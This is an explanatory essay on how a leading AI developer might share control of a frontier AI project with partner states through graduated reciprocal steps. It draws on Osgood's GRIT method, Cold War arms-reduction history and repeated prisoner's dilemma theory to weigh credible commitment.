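# Graduated reciprocal steps toward sharing control of a frontier AI project

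## What would be handed over, and why is a promise to do it hard to believe?

In a graduated handover, one side transfers control over something valuable in many small steps, waiting after each step for the receiving side to respond. The case considered here is hypothetical, because nobody has yet transferred control of a frontier AI project in this way. Such a project consists of the staff, computers and software with which a company or a state builds the most capable AI systems of its day. One government or company, the *leader*, is ahead in frontier AI and has promised to share control of its project with other states or bodies, its *partners*. The *handover* is the whole process by which the leader passes knowledge, assets and decision rights to a joint body.

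The *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are at the centre of any such project. They are a very large file, and whoever has a copy and enough computing power can run the model and decide who else may use it.

Partners have reasons to dislike having to ask for access to AI systems. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes middle-sized economies as facing a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts foreign AI systems exposes its data to the supplier, who can also restrict or cut off the service, but one that holds back risks falling behind in productivity, science and arms. The paper estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, with China at 15 and the European Union at 5.

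In its extreme form, the fear is of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, caution that such an advantage may not be possible. Its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. But adversaries can act on the fear before they know whether it is well founded, and the most extreme step they might take is preventive war.

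American companies, not the American government, currently have the strongest drive and ability to build such systems, so it is a little unclear whose promise the partners would be weighing. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems. The government may buy the capabilities or draw closer to the companies, and foreign observers may assume a close link whether or not one exists. Chinese military researchers, for instance, connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, with American state power. A company's promise of a handover would also give the partners little assurance if the company's government could overrule it.

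A leader might offer to share control to lower the risk of war. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as work in progress, adds that partners can share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee the leader priority access to chips. (In the note, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) Countries that make essential parts of the chip supply chain could also threaten to withhold them from the leader or supply them to China.

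### What the leader could share

A step is *reversible* if the leader can take back the concession with little loss, and *irreversible* if the leader cannot take it back. The main candidates are sorted by that test below.

| What the leader shares | Reversible or irreversible | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information, such as test results and known faults | Irreversible | Partners cannot unlearn it, though the leader can stop sending more |
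| Access to running models | Reversible | The model stays on the leader's machines, and the leader can cut the connection |
| Revenue | Reversible for future payments, mostly irreversible for past ones | The leader can stop paying but will struggle to get money back |
| Computing power | Reversible on the leader's territory, largely irreversible on a partner's | Whoever has physical possession of the chips has the last word |
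| Votes | Reversible in practice while the leader alone holds the machines and weights | The leader can ignore a result it dislikes |
| Training methods | Irreversible | A known method works for anyone with the chips and data to use it |
| Model weights | Irreversible | A full copy runs without the leader's consent |

An irreversible step can still be small, and its effect can fade. A leader that warns others about a fault in a model cannot take the warning back, but may give up almost nothing by sending it. Weights go out of date, and a partner with a copy of an old model is still behind a leader who has trained two newer ones. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen's essay on what the United States might offer other countries, suggests that the country could share models one to three generations old while keeping its technological edge. A single transfer of weights would therefore not amount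 to a handover. Partners would need each new generation as it came, or the methods and computing power to train their own.

Justen also separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. The essay's examples of power-sharing include model weights and a veto over important decisions about frontier AI. These two differ under the table's test, because the leader cannot take back weights it has shared but can stop honouring a veto unless something physical enforces it. Justen notes that benefits the giver can revoke need more credibility behind them. This is a problem for anyone planning a sequence of steps, because the concessions a nervous leader will find easiest to make are also the weakest evidence of how it will behave later.

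### Why the promise is hard to believe

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines making a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out would be impossible or would leave one much worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Game theorists also require a reason for that belief, and this stricter sense is the useful one for a handover. In this sense, a *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because, when the time comes, keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible.

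An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose the leader's project will be worth 100 if the partners contribute their money, chips and researchers and close their own rival programmes. The leader promises to keep 60 and give the partners 40. Without a deal, the leader continues alone and gets 50, while the partners keep their weaker programmes and get 10, so both sides prefer the deal.

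The promise is hard to believe because the partners contribute first and the leader shares afterwards. Once the contributions are in, the leader can keep the whole 100. Suppose damaged reputation and lost trade would reduce that by 10. The leader then gets 90 by breaking the promise and 60 by keeping it, so it breaks it. The partners, who have closed their programmes, get 0. They can foresee this from the start, so they refuse to join, and the leader ends up with 50 and the partners with 10, instead of 60 and 40.

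Even if the leader sincerely means to keep the promise when making it, and the partners know this, they may doubt that it will still want to keep it later.

In this example, either a penalty of more than 40 for breach or an arrangement that puts the partners' 40 out of the leader's reach would rescue the deal. Patell and Guest make a similar distinction between costly signals, such as a public pledge that a government would suffer for breaking, and "foreclosure guarantees", which are actions that make the feared behaviour very difficult or impossible. They study a different promise (that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which it could keep without sharing anything), but the same logic applies. Once a partner able to run the model has a current copy of the weights, the leader can no longer cut the partner off from that model, which no pledge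 could ensure.

Penalties have a particular weakness with AI, because the project's value could outgrow them. If the project turns out ten times as valuable as everybody expected, the promised shares become 600 and 400. If the penalty is still 10, the leader gets 600 by keeping the promise and 990 by breaking it, and only a penalty above 400 would deter the leader. Patell and Guest point out that sums of money that look very large today could look trivial after a burst of AI-driven growth. They treat this as part of the *power shift* problem, in which a change in relative strength makes a promise worth breaking later though it was worth making earlier. They also describe the *type shift*, a change in what the leader wants, which can come from new people in office or from new ambitions in the same people.

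The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the partners are sure the leader will cheat them. They could join without being sure that it will keep its promise. If they gain 40 when the leader keeps its promise, 0 when it does not, and 10 from staying out, joining is better on average when they think the chance of it keeping its promise is above one in four. If their own programmes were good enough to make staying out worth 30, that chance would have to be above three in four. Stronger partners are therefore harder to convince, although they are also more able to retaliate. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about reassurance in general. Reassuring adversaries is very difficult if they are certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them, but much easier if they doubt either of these things. Adversaries may also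 expect any such advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until they catch up.

### Where the proposals would end up

Several writers have sketched a joint body that might control the project after a handover. The most detailed sketch is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", which takes its name and much of its structure from the international satellite organisation. The body would have nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their role in the chip supply chain. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them, with 10 per cent reserved for countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only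 countries would vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. No major decision could pass if the United States opposed it, and any four founders could block one that the United States wanted. That veto would be a real limit on American power, but control would still be far from equal.

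Forethought's plan includes physical and technical safeguards to enforce the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require at least two-thirds of the founders. Forethought says these measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. In the numerical example, this amounts to trying to keep the leader from getting the 40.

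Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies, but is much less hopeful about votes. Belfield expects the United States to remain the primary decision-maker and to notify or consult the rest, because any voting system risks gridlock or an outvoted American government. The partnership is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost, got limited access, and could object or leave. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services, but one option would send the trained weights to licensed organisations in each participating country, with monitoring to prevent copying. Belfield's partners might therefore hold a working model but have no vote, whereas Forethought's would have votes but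 hold only a locked fragment of the weights. "Sharing control" could mean either arrangement, so a partner should want to know which one it is being promised.

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues describes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with serious AI talent and resources but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool their computers, researchers and data to build frontier models without the United States or China. No leader hands anything over in this plan, but it still bears on a handover because the partners might turn to it if they disbelieved a leader's promise to share control. The better this alternative looks, the more they can ask for. How good it looks is debatable. By the blueprint's own count, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 top-end AI chips (in equivalents of Nvidia's H100) in October 2025, against roughly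 1,079,000 in the United States. Its case relies on planned European facilities and on cleverer use of smaller resources.

None of these plans includes China as a founding member. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the American and Chinese governments back a single laboratory together. Belfield considers such a project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. A rival would be harder to persuade than allies, who already share intelligence and weapons programmes with the United States and have some record of its promises to go on. The rival would have almost no such history to rely on.

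These designs specify the final arrangement in far more detail than the order of steps toward it. Belfield sets out five phases: agree on a pilot project, run it, raise the investment with each new generation of chips, bring in the remaining private and national projects, and reach agreements with adversaries. Participants would build trust along the way. The project grows from phase to phase, but no decision passes from Washington to the allies. Forethought would sell equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, and its draft treaty is an interim one, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The treaty has no timetable for moving control from the leader to the joint body, though the bridge powers' blueprint does not need one.

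Justen comes closest to describing a method, in a short passage that lists "phased implementation with reversible steps" among the ways to make such agreements believable. Each side would take small steps it could undo, to build trust before larger commitments. China, for example, might halt part of its frontier AI work without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke the agreement. In the same essay, Justen warns that the usual ways of making commitments credible may stop working at a late stage, when the leader could break nearly any commitment with little consequence, and leaves that problem for others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists trust-based ways of reducing a race between nations, and the historical precedents for them, among its open research questions.

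The psychologist Charles Osgood developed a method of this general kind during the Cold War. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, makes it without waiting for a bargain, and makes larger ones if the other side reciprocates. No published work appears to apply GRIT to the handover of an AI project, so the application has to be built from Osgood's method, the theory of reciprocity, and the record of earlier phased handovers and reductions.

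Graduated steps face a timing problem. A leader can give access, revenue and votes early and with little sacrifice, and can take them all back once it no longer needs its partners. Current weights, training methods and computing power on foreign soil are much harder to take back, so a cautious leader will want to hand them over last. By then it may be strong enough not to bother. It is unclear whether small steps can lead to these harder-to-reverse ones before that happens.

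## How does Osgood's method work, and what is the evidence for it?

Osgood set out GRIT in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), a book addressed to the United States during the Cold War. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which one side builds weapons because it feels threatened, the other takes them as a threat and builds more of its own, and the first concludes that it was right to be afraid. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a meeting of Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that the great powers had become geared to respond to each other's moves. If threats produced threats in this way, conciliatory moves might produce conciliatory ones, which he called "an arms race in reverse".

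Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, quotes Mulford Sibley's remark that the arms race grew out of a series of unilateral acts, and that the real question is whether unilateral acts for peace can work as well. They may not, because a government can often benefit from a rival's concession without responding to it, while ignoring a rival's new missiles puts it in danger. Osgood's rules are largely an attempt to overcome this problem.

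### The rules

The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of the book's rules. Under the first, the initiator takes riskier steps only as the opponent reciprocates. The opening concession is small, so the initiator loses little if the opponent ignores or exploits it. The prospect of larger concessions gives the opponent a reason to reciprocate.

The initiator keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. Osgood called nuclear forces "a security base from which to take limited risks" (quoted in Heinrich, *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*). A government that could still destroy an attacker can risk being wrong about its opponent's intentions. Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that Osgood expanded his criteria to ten in 1980 and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defected.

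The steps should also vary in kind and place. Osgood's list includes cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as disarmament. A government that made all its concessions in one region, or in one class of weapon, would eventually be weak there. Variety also makes it harder for the opponent to attribute the whole series to a local motive, such as a tight military budget. The opponent should not be able to predict the field, place or time of a step before it is announced, so that it has less chance to prepare to exploit the concession or to hold out for one it knows is coming.

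The initiator announces each step publicly before carrying it out, presents it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. Without the announcement, an opponent might mistake a troop withdrawal for a cost-saving measure or a regrouping. The publicity also puts pressure on both sides, because the initiator will look bad if it does not follow through and the opponent will look bad if it does nothing.

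Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, a study of American and Soviet restraint outside formal treaties, give an example of a first step. One government announces that it has removed 50 warheads from missiles it will eventually dismantle, that it plans to remove more, and that it will not hide the work from satellites. It invites its rival to do something similar, without specifying what or insisting on a concession of equal value.

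Another rule is that the initiator should keep taking steps for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond, and even if tension rises elsewhere. After years of distrust, an opponent is likely to dismiss the first step as propaganda, and its bureaucracy may take months to agree on a response to the second. This rule is compatible with the first, under which risk grows only with reciprocation, if the initiator keeps its steps roughly the same modest size while it waits and takes larger ones only after the opponent reciprocates. Osgood also insisted on sincerity because he expected both allies and enemies to see through a pretence fairly soon.

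GRIT differs from two similar strategies. In tit-for-tat, the initiator takes one cooperative step and then copies whatever the other side did last. It doesn't invite the other side to reciprocate, and it waits for a response before taking a second step. In conditional reciprocity, the initiator states its condition in advance. For example, it offers to take 100 warheads off its missiles if the rival does the same or the equivalent. Someone using GRIT would tolerate silence for a while but, as Bunn and Holloway describe it, would probably still retaliate if the opponent took advantage of a concession. These distinctions matter for judging the evidence because several episodes that people credit to GRIT look more like conditional reciprocity.

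### The exchange of 1963

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for a relaxation of tension and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test there. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed on a "hotline" between the two capitals. The Soviet Union paused its own tests. It also accepted in principle a treaty that would leave underground testing legal, which Bunn and Holloway call a major concession from its long-held position. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that summer.

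In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the exchange had begun to stall by the autumn. In his account, the administration worried that public hopes for further agreements were too high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so Washington had to respond to proposals it had not chosen or spoil the mood it had created. Osgood, who compared the process to courtship, had expected the two sides to take turns leading, but the American government seems to have been less comfortable following.

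Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), says that Etzioni missed the initiatives that continued under President Johnson. Bunn and Holloway report that, after private talks, both countries froze their military budgets and cut actual or planned production of nuclear material for weapons. The Soviet Union also withdrew about 20,000 troops from East Germany, and the United States withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany. Distrust then grew again with Khrushchev's removal in October 1964 and the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1965, and the exchange ended. The episode was therefore longer and more substantial than Etzioni thought, though it still lasted less than two years.

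Sources disagree about whether Kennedy was using GRIT. Matthew Bunn says Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood points to entries for the book in the guide to Kennedy's papers, one of which records a copy that somebody in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sent in. These entries show that the book reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it. Bundy could speak with authority only about his own knowledge, and he was speaking some two decades later.

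Kennedy's actions only partly fit GRIT. His speech closely matched Osgood's idea of changing how an enemy sees you, but the test halt depended on Soviet restraint, so Bunn and Holloway class it as conditional. The speech also announced high-level talks on a test ban in Moscow in July, as Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that month, so the two governments had already arranged to negotiate. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional measures of the 1960s after the Cuban crisis. The episode is therefore good evidence that concessions can build on one another quickly, but weaker evidence for making them without any prior understanding. Clinton St. Quarterly adds that many of the gestures were mainly psychological and that neither side gave up anything that would rule out its later options.

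### Experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can change the strategy while keeping everything else the same. They have mostly used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had 48 people play 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some subjects got a handwritten note that amounted to an offer to cooperate if they did. Others got an unconditional note in the style of GRIT, saying the opponent would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points. A third group got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the GRIT note worked better, particularly in the last ten rounds,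 when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

A similar experiment with 96 subjects varied who chose first, to test whether people would take advantage of an opponent who had to move first. The simulated opponent announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. Subjects who faced this strategy cooperated more than a control group, even when they chose second and could exploit the opponent's move. The difference persisted after the retaliation stopped.

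Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, compared GRIT with tit-for-tat. The 80 subjects had six options in each round instead of two, so they could cooperate by degrees, and the instructions described the game as an arms race. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT combined with communication drew the most. This supports Osgood's rule about announcements, since explaining a concession seems to add to the effect of the concession itself.

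Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory work and studies of relations between countries. Both kinds of research supported general reciprocity, with unilateral concessions to break a deadlock. This differs slightly from GRIT because it uses concessions to restart a stuck relationship and otherwise relies on ordinary reciprocity.

The players in these games were individuals competing for small stakes, without allies, voters or generals to satisfy, and they normally saw what the other player had done. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, built a more realistic game in which players could request an inspection of the other's weapons, refuse one, or launch a surprise attack. Most GRIT experiments left out such complications.

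A more serious problem in applying these experiments to a handover is that the experimenters programmed the initiator to keep its word. They were measuring whether a conciliatory strategy persuades the other player to cooperate, and it generally does. Partners in an AI project would want to know whether a leader with a growing advantage would go on making larger concessions, which the experiments did not test.

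### The end of the Cold War

On 7 December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without waiting for negotiations or asking for a specific response. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and reduce its forces in those countries by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. Bunn and Holloway consider this the clearest case of GRIT, with the most important long-term results. The withdrawals from Eastern Europe were larger than any that NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks.

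NATO answered in May 1989 by offering limits on combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss. It also gave up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany. Senior Soviet officers thought these concessions were far too small. By 1991, many Soviet conservatives saw the process as a disaster, and many of them supported the attempted coup against Gorbachev that August. Osgood's rules do much more to protect a country from its rival than to protect its leader from critics at home.

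The reciprocal nuclear arms reductions of 1991 began just after the failed coup against Gorbachev, when Moscow's hold on the other Soviet republics was weakening and thousands of short-range nuclear weapons were scattered across them. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its non-strategic nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles. The main exception was a few hundred aircraft bombs in Western Europe. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make his own steps depend on it. Gorbachev replied eight days later with steps that went further.

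| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, eight days later |
|---|---|---|
| Non-strategic weapons | More than 3,000 to dismantle and more than 1,000 to put in central storage | More than 10,000 to withdraw and then dismantle |
| Where they came from | Bases abroad and surface ships | Warsaw Pact countries, non-Russian republics and naval vessels |
| Forces taken off alert | Long-range bombers, and missiles already due for dismantling under the START I treaty | Strategic bombers and about 500 intercontinental missiles |
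| Missile development | Several advanced programmes ended | Certain programmes ended |
| Inspection of the other side | None | None |

The two leaders announced all this in little more than a week, while a treaty would probably have taken years and would have needed the consent of the US Senate. Carrying it out took much longer. Bunn and Holloway cite 1998 reports that Russia and the United States were dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year.

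By then, the two governments had no comprehensive agreement on how to count or verify the dismantled weapons and the material that came out of them. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had offered to place material from the warheads under international safeguards once a new storage building was ready, but negotiations on this had not succeeded. Each side could therefore be fairly confident that the other had made a large change, but could not confirm its size. That uncertainty may be tolerable when both sides keep thousands of other warheads. It would be less tolerable if a single undeclared item could undo the bargain, as an undeclared copy of some model weights might.

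### How much of this is due to GRIT?

A fair test of GRIT has to include failures, because looking only at successful exchanges of concessions will always show that it works. Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, forced on the Soviet Union by its economy, and made no cooperative response. Khrushchev abandoned his latest round of cuts in 1961 amid the crisis over Berlin. Defenders of GRIT could reply, correctly, that he had not followed its rules, because he boasted about his missiles and promised to bury capitalism while he was making the concessions. But the method is hard to test if its defenders can always find a broken rule after a failure.

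Bunn and Holloway partly avoid this problem by surveying both successes and failures from the 1950s to the 1990s. Their results fit poorly with Osgood's method. All but one of the measures that drew a response between 1957 and 1972 were conditional, and the exception, mutual restraint from attacking reconnaissance satellites, came from tit-for-tat. National leaders seem to prefer stating what they want in return, partly because it protects them from critics at home and makes the rival's response less uncertain.

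Statistical work on relations between the great powers is more favourable. Bunn and Holloway report that Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), found GRIT had been much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single concession, with no request for a response, was apparently not enough to overcome inertia in the rival's bureaucracy. But this comparison doesn't show how GRIT performs against conditional offers. Taken together, the findings suggest that leaders seldom try GRIT in its full form and that it can have unusually large effects when they do, though the evidence for those effects depends heavily on Gorbachev's case.

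Another objection is that concessions result from better relations rather than cause them. Daniel Druckman, whose argument Heinrich summarises, thought that real enemies would get stuck at the start, because any step large enough to draw a response would leave the initiator exposed. The history gives him some support. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments before Kennedy spoke. By December 1988, the superpowers were on better terms than at any time since the Second World War. In 1991 both sides had good reason to worry about stray warheads, so Bush was inviting Gorbachev to do something that was already in Soviet interests and had begun in some of the republics.

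Heinrich replies that a long series of small steps avoids Druckman's dilemma, because each step is safe and the persistence makes it harder to portray the initiator as an enemy waiting to cheat. The best historical support comes from the years just after Stalin's death in 1953, when Soviet conciliation helped bring about a summit in Geneva and a treaty on Austria in 1955, despite high distrust. This is not much evidence, and Khrushchev's later cuts achieved little. Druckman's objection applies less to a handover between allies, who would start with reasonable relations and need only extend them.

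The most important objection for a handover is that the steps concede too little. Etzioni wanted steps whose weight was mainly psychological, whereas Osgood thought that some had to reduce the military threat to the other side. According to the theory of costly signals, a concession is informative only if someone planning to cheat would be reluctant to make it. A cheat could easily have installed a hotline but would have been reluctant to make Gorbachev's tank cuts, so GRIT is not limited to gestures.

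But even steps that require real sacrifice may not ensure cooperation later. Bidgood reports an argument by Nicholas Wheeler (2018) that nothing in GRIT ensures that the parties will remain trustworthy when the stakes are higher, while the temptation to behave opportunistically grows with each round. A leader that has kept nine small promises to its partner might still break a large one. Osgood would presumably answer that the tenth step should be only a little larger than the ninth. This helps if every step can be kept small, but it may not be possible to divide a transfer of current model weights into small steps.

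### When the initiator is far ahead

Osgood designed GRIT for two superpowers that could destroy each other. A large lead worsens the problem of low-risk steps, because the stronger side risks even less with its early concessions. Lawler (1992) argues that unequal power leads to more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones than equal power does. If this applies to governments, the leading side would be less inclined to start a series of concessions, even though it would risk the least by doing so.

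The weaker side may also have nothing comparable to offer in return. President Carter's administration ran into this problem when it wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that the Soviet Union did not have. It asked for a concession in another area, but the Soviet government offered a mutual renunciation of neutron bombs, which Washington rejected as inadequate. GRIT is more flexible than such a bargain because the initiator does not require a response of the same kind. Partners in an AI project could offer money, researchers or priority in chip supply in return for access to a model. The two sides might still value these things very differently, and under Osgood's first rule the leader would stop enlarging its steps if it thought the responses were too small.

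States are also reluctant to give ground where they lead by most. In the late 1980s, the United States and NATO refused to consider cuts in naval forces, the cuts Soviet officers most wanted. But Gorbachev agreed to huge unequal cuts in tanks and artillery to eliminate the Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO. This is an encouraging precedent for a leading side giving up its advantage, though the Soviet Union kept a nuclear arsenal that could deter an attack, so the concession left Osgood's "security base" intact.

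In a full handover, the leader would share the advantage it might be relying on for its security. Osgood's rules allow it to share a great deal before that point, but they give it no reason to go further. If the partners answer the leader's early steps by closing their own AI programmes or giving up their hold over chip supplies, they lose their means of responding if the leader stops. They too would need a security base, so it makes sense for them to respond with concessions they can withdraw, at least until the leader has handed over something it cannot take back.

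## Why can small steps work where one large exchange cannot?

If each side makes only concessions that it can withdraw or bear to lose, neither has to rely much on the other's good faith at any one time. Schelling (1960) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* how to build a whole bargain this way. In his example, two parties are each willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second may prefer to keep the money, and because both can foresee this, they may never agree. Schelling's solution is to divide each contribution into many small payments, such as a hundred of $10,000, so that neither party ever has more than $10,000 at risk and each can stop as soon as the other does.

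The same division helps with the invented project worth 100, in which the leader promised to keep 60 and give its partners 40. Suppose the 100 comes in ten equal parts. The partners contribute to one part at a time, winding down a tenth of their own programmes each time, and continue only if the leader has shared the part before. By keeping all of the first part, the leader gets 10 instead of 6. The partners then stop, and the leader goes on alone, earning 5 from each of the nine remaining parts instead of 6. It has gained 4 and lost 9, so it does better to share, even if breaking the promise carries no other penalty. (The sum comes out differently when only a few parts remain, which is a serious problem for any sequence with a known end.)

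The method works only if the future is worth more to each side than the gain from cheating now, and if both sides know this. Schelling therefore suggests negotiating minor matters first, for "practice", so that each side can show that it understands the long-term value of good faith. Each side must also be able to see whether the other has done its part, so the bargain may have to specify something observable instead of what the parties care about. For instance, an employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays him by his sales.

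Dividing a bargain also makes it easier to break a little at a time. Schelling points out that someone facing a single large threat can proceed in steps too small to trigger it. A leader could do this by delaying one month's access to a model and slightly reducing the next month's. If the partners' only response is to leave the arrangement, they will probably tolerate a lot of this. Schelling's remedy is to divide the punishment as well. A government giving foreign aid can threaten a small cut for each small misuse of funds, which the recipient is more likely to believe than a threat to end the aid altogether.

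### When does tit-for-tat hold?

Game theorists study such exchanges with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet many times and remember what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025) labels the four payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. For the repeated version, theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that the players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

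| A player's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| The player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Moving in turn does not help. The encyclopedia quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. The first farmer has no reason to return his neighbour's help once his harvest is in, so the neighbour never offers it, and both lose their crops.

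Repetition changes this if the players care enough about later rounds. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

Suppose a player's opponent uses tit-for-tat. Because the opponent looks back only one round, there are just two ways of cheating to check.

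- **Defecting for good.** The player gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Those losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2.
- **Defecting once and then cooperating.** The gain is again 2. In the next round the opponent copies the defection while the player cooperates, so the player gets 0 instead of 3, and after that both cooperate again. Cooperating throughout is at least as good if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

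A single defection is harder to deter because the punishment lasts only one round. Defecting in every other round leads to the same threshold. Tit-for-tat therefore holds between two self-interested players only if both have a discount factor of at least 2/3. With other payoffs, δ must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). The leader and its partners would each have to meet this condition with their own payoffs. A leader who could get 5.5 by cheating, instead of 5, would need a discount factor of at least 5/6.

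The size of the stakes does not change this result. Dividing every payoff by ten shrinks the gain from cheating and the later loss in the same proportion, so the threshold is still 2/3. Small steps limit the damage if one side has misjudged the other, but they do not in themselves make cheating less attractive.

More frequent steps can make an impatient leader willing to cooperate. Suppose the leader values next year's payoffs at half of this year's. With one step a year, its discount factor from one step to the next is 0.5, and it will cheat. With two steps a year, the factor is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and it will cooperate. This only works if its partners can detect a breach and respond within six months. If they need a year to detect one, the leader can cheat twice before they respond, so the extra step gives it no more reason to cooperate.

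A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither can do better by cooperating alone. The encyclopedia cites a "folk theorem" that equilibria exist with any amount of mutual cooperation, from none to full. The theory can't predict which of these a distrustful leader and its partners would end up in.

### Tournaments and mistakes

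In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game against each other. Tit-for-tat won both, including the second, whose 63 entrants had all seen the first results. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it went back to cooperating once the opponent did, and it was easy to understand.

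Later work has weakened these conclusions. In a 2005 tournament that closely followed Axelrod's, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of 50. *Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter, cites a 2024 study in which Glynatsi, Knight and Harper examined 45,600 tournaments and found that Axelrod's principles do not hold in general. A strategy's success depends heavily on the other strategies it meets. This matters less for a handover, because a leader would be dealing with a few known partners and not many strangers. These findings also don't change the arithmetic of the threshold.

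Mistakes are a bigger worry. If a technical fault cuts off the partners' access to a model, they may think it was deliberate and hold back their next contribution. The leader then retaliates, and the two sides take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. In a long game with any error rate above zero and below one half, two players using tit-for-tat get the same average payoff as if they chose at random. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, that average is (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25, instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

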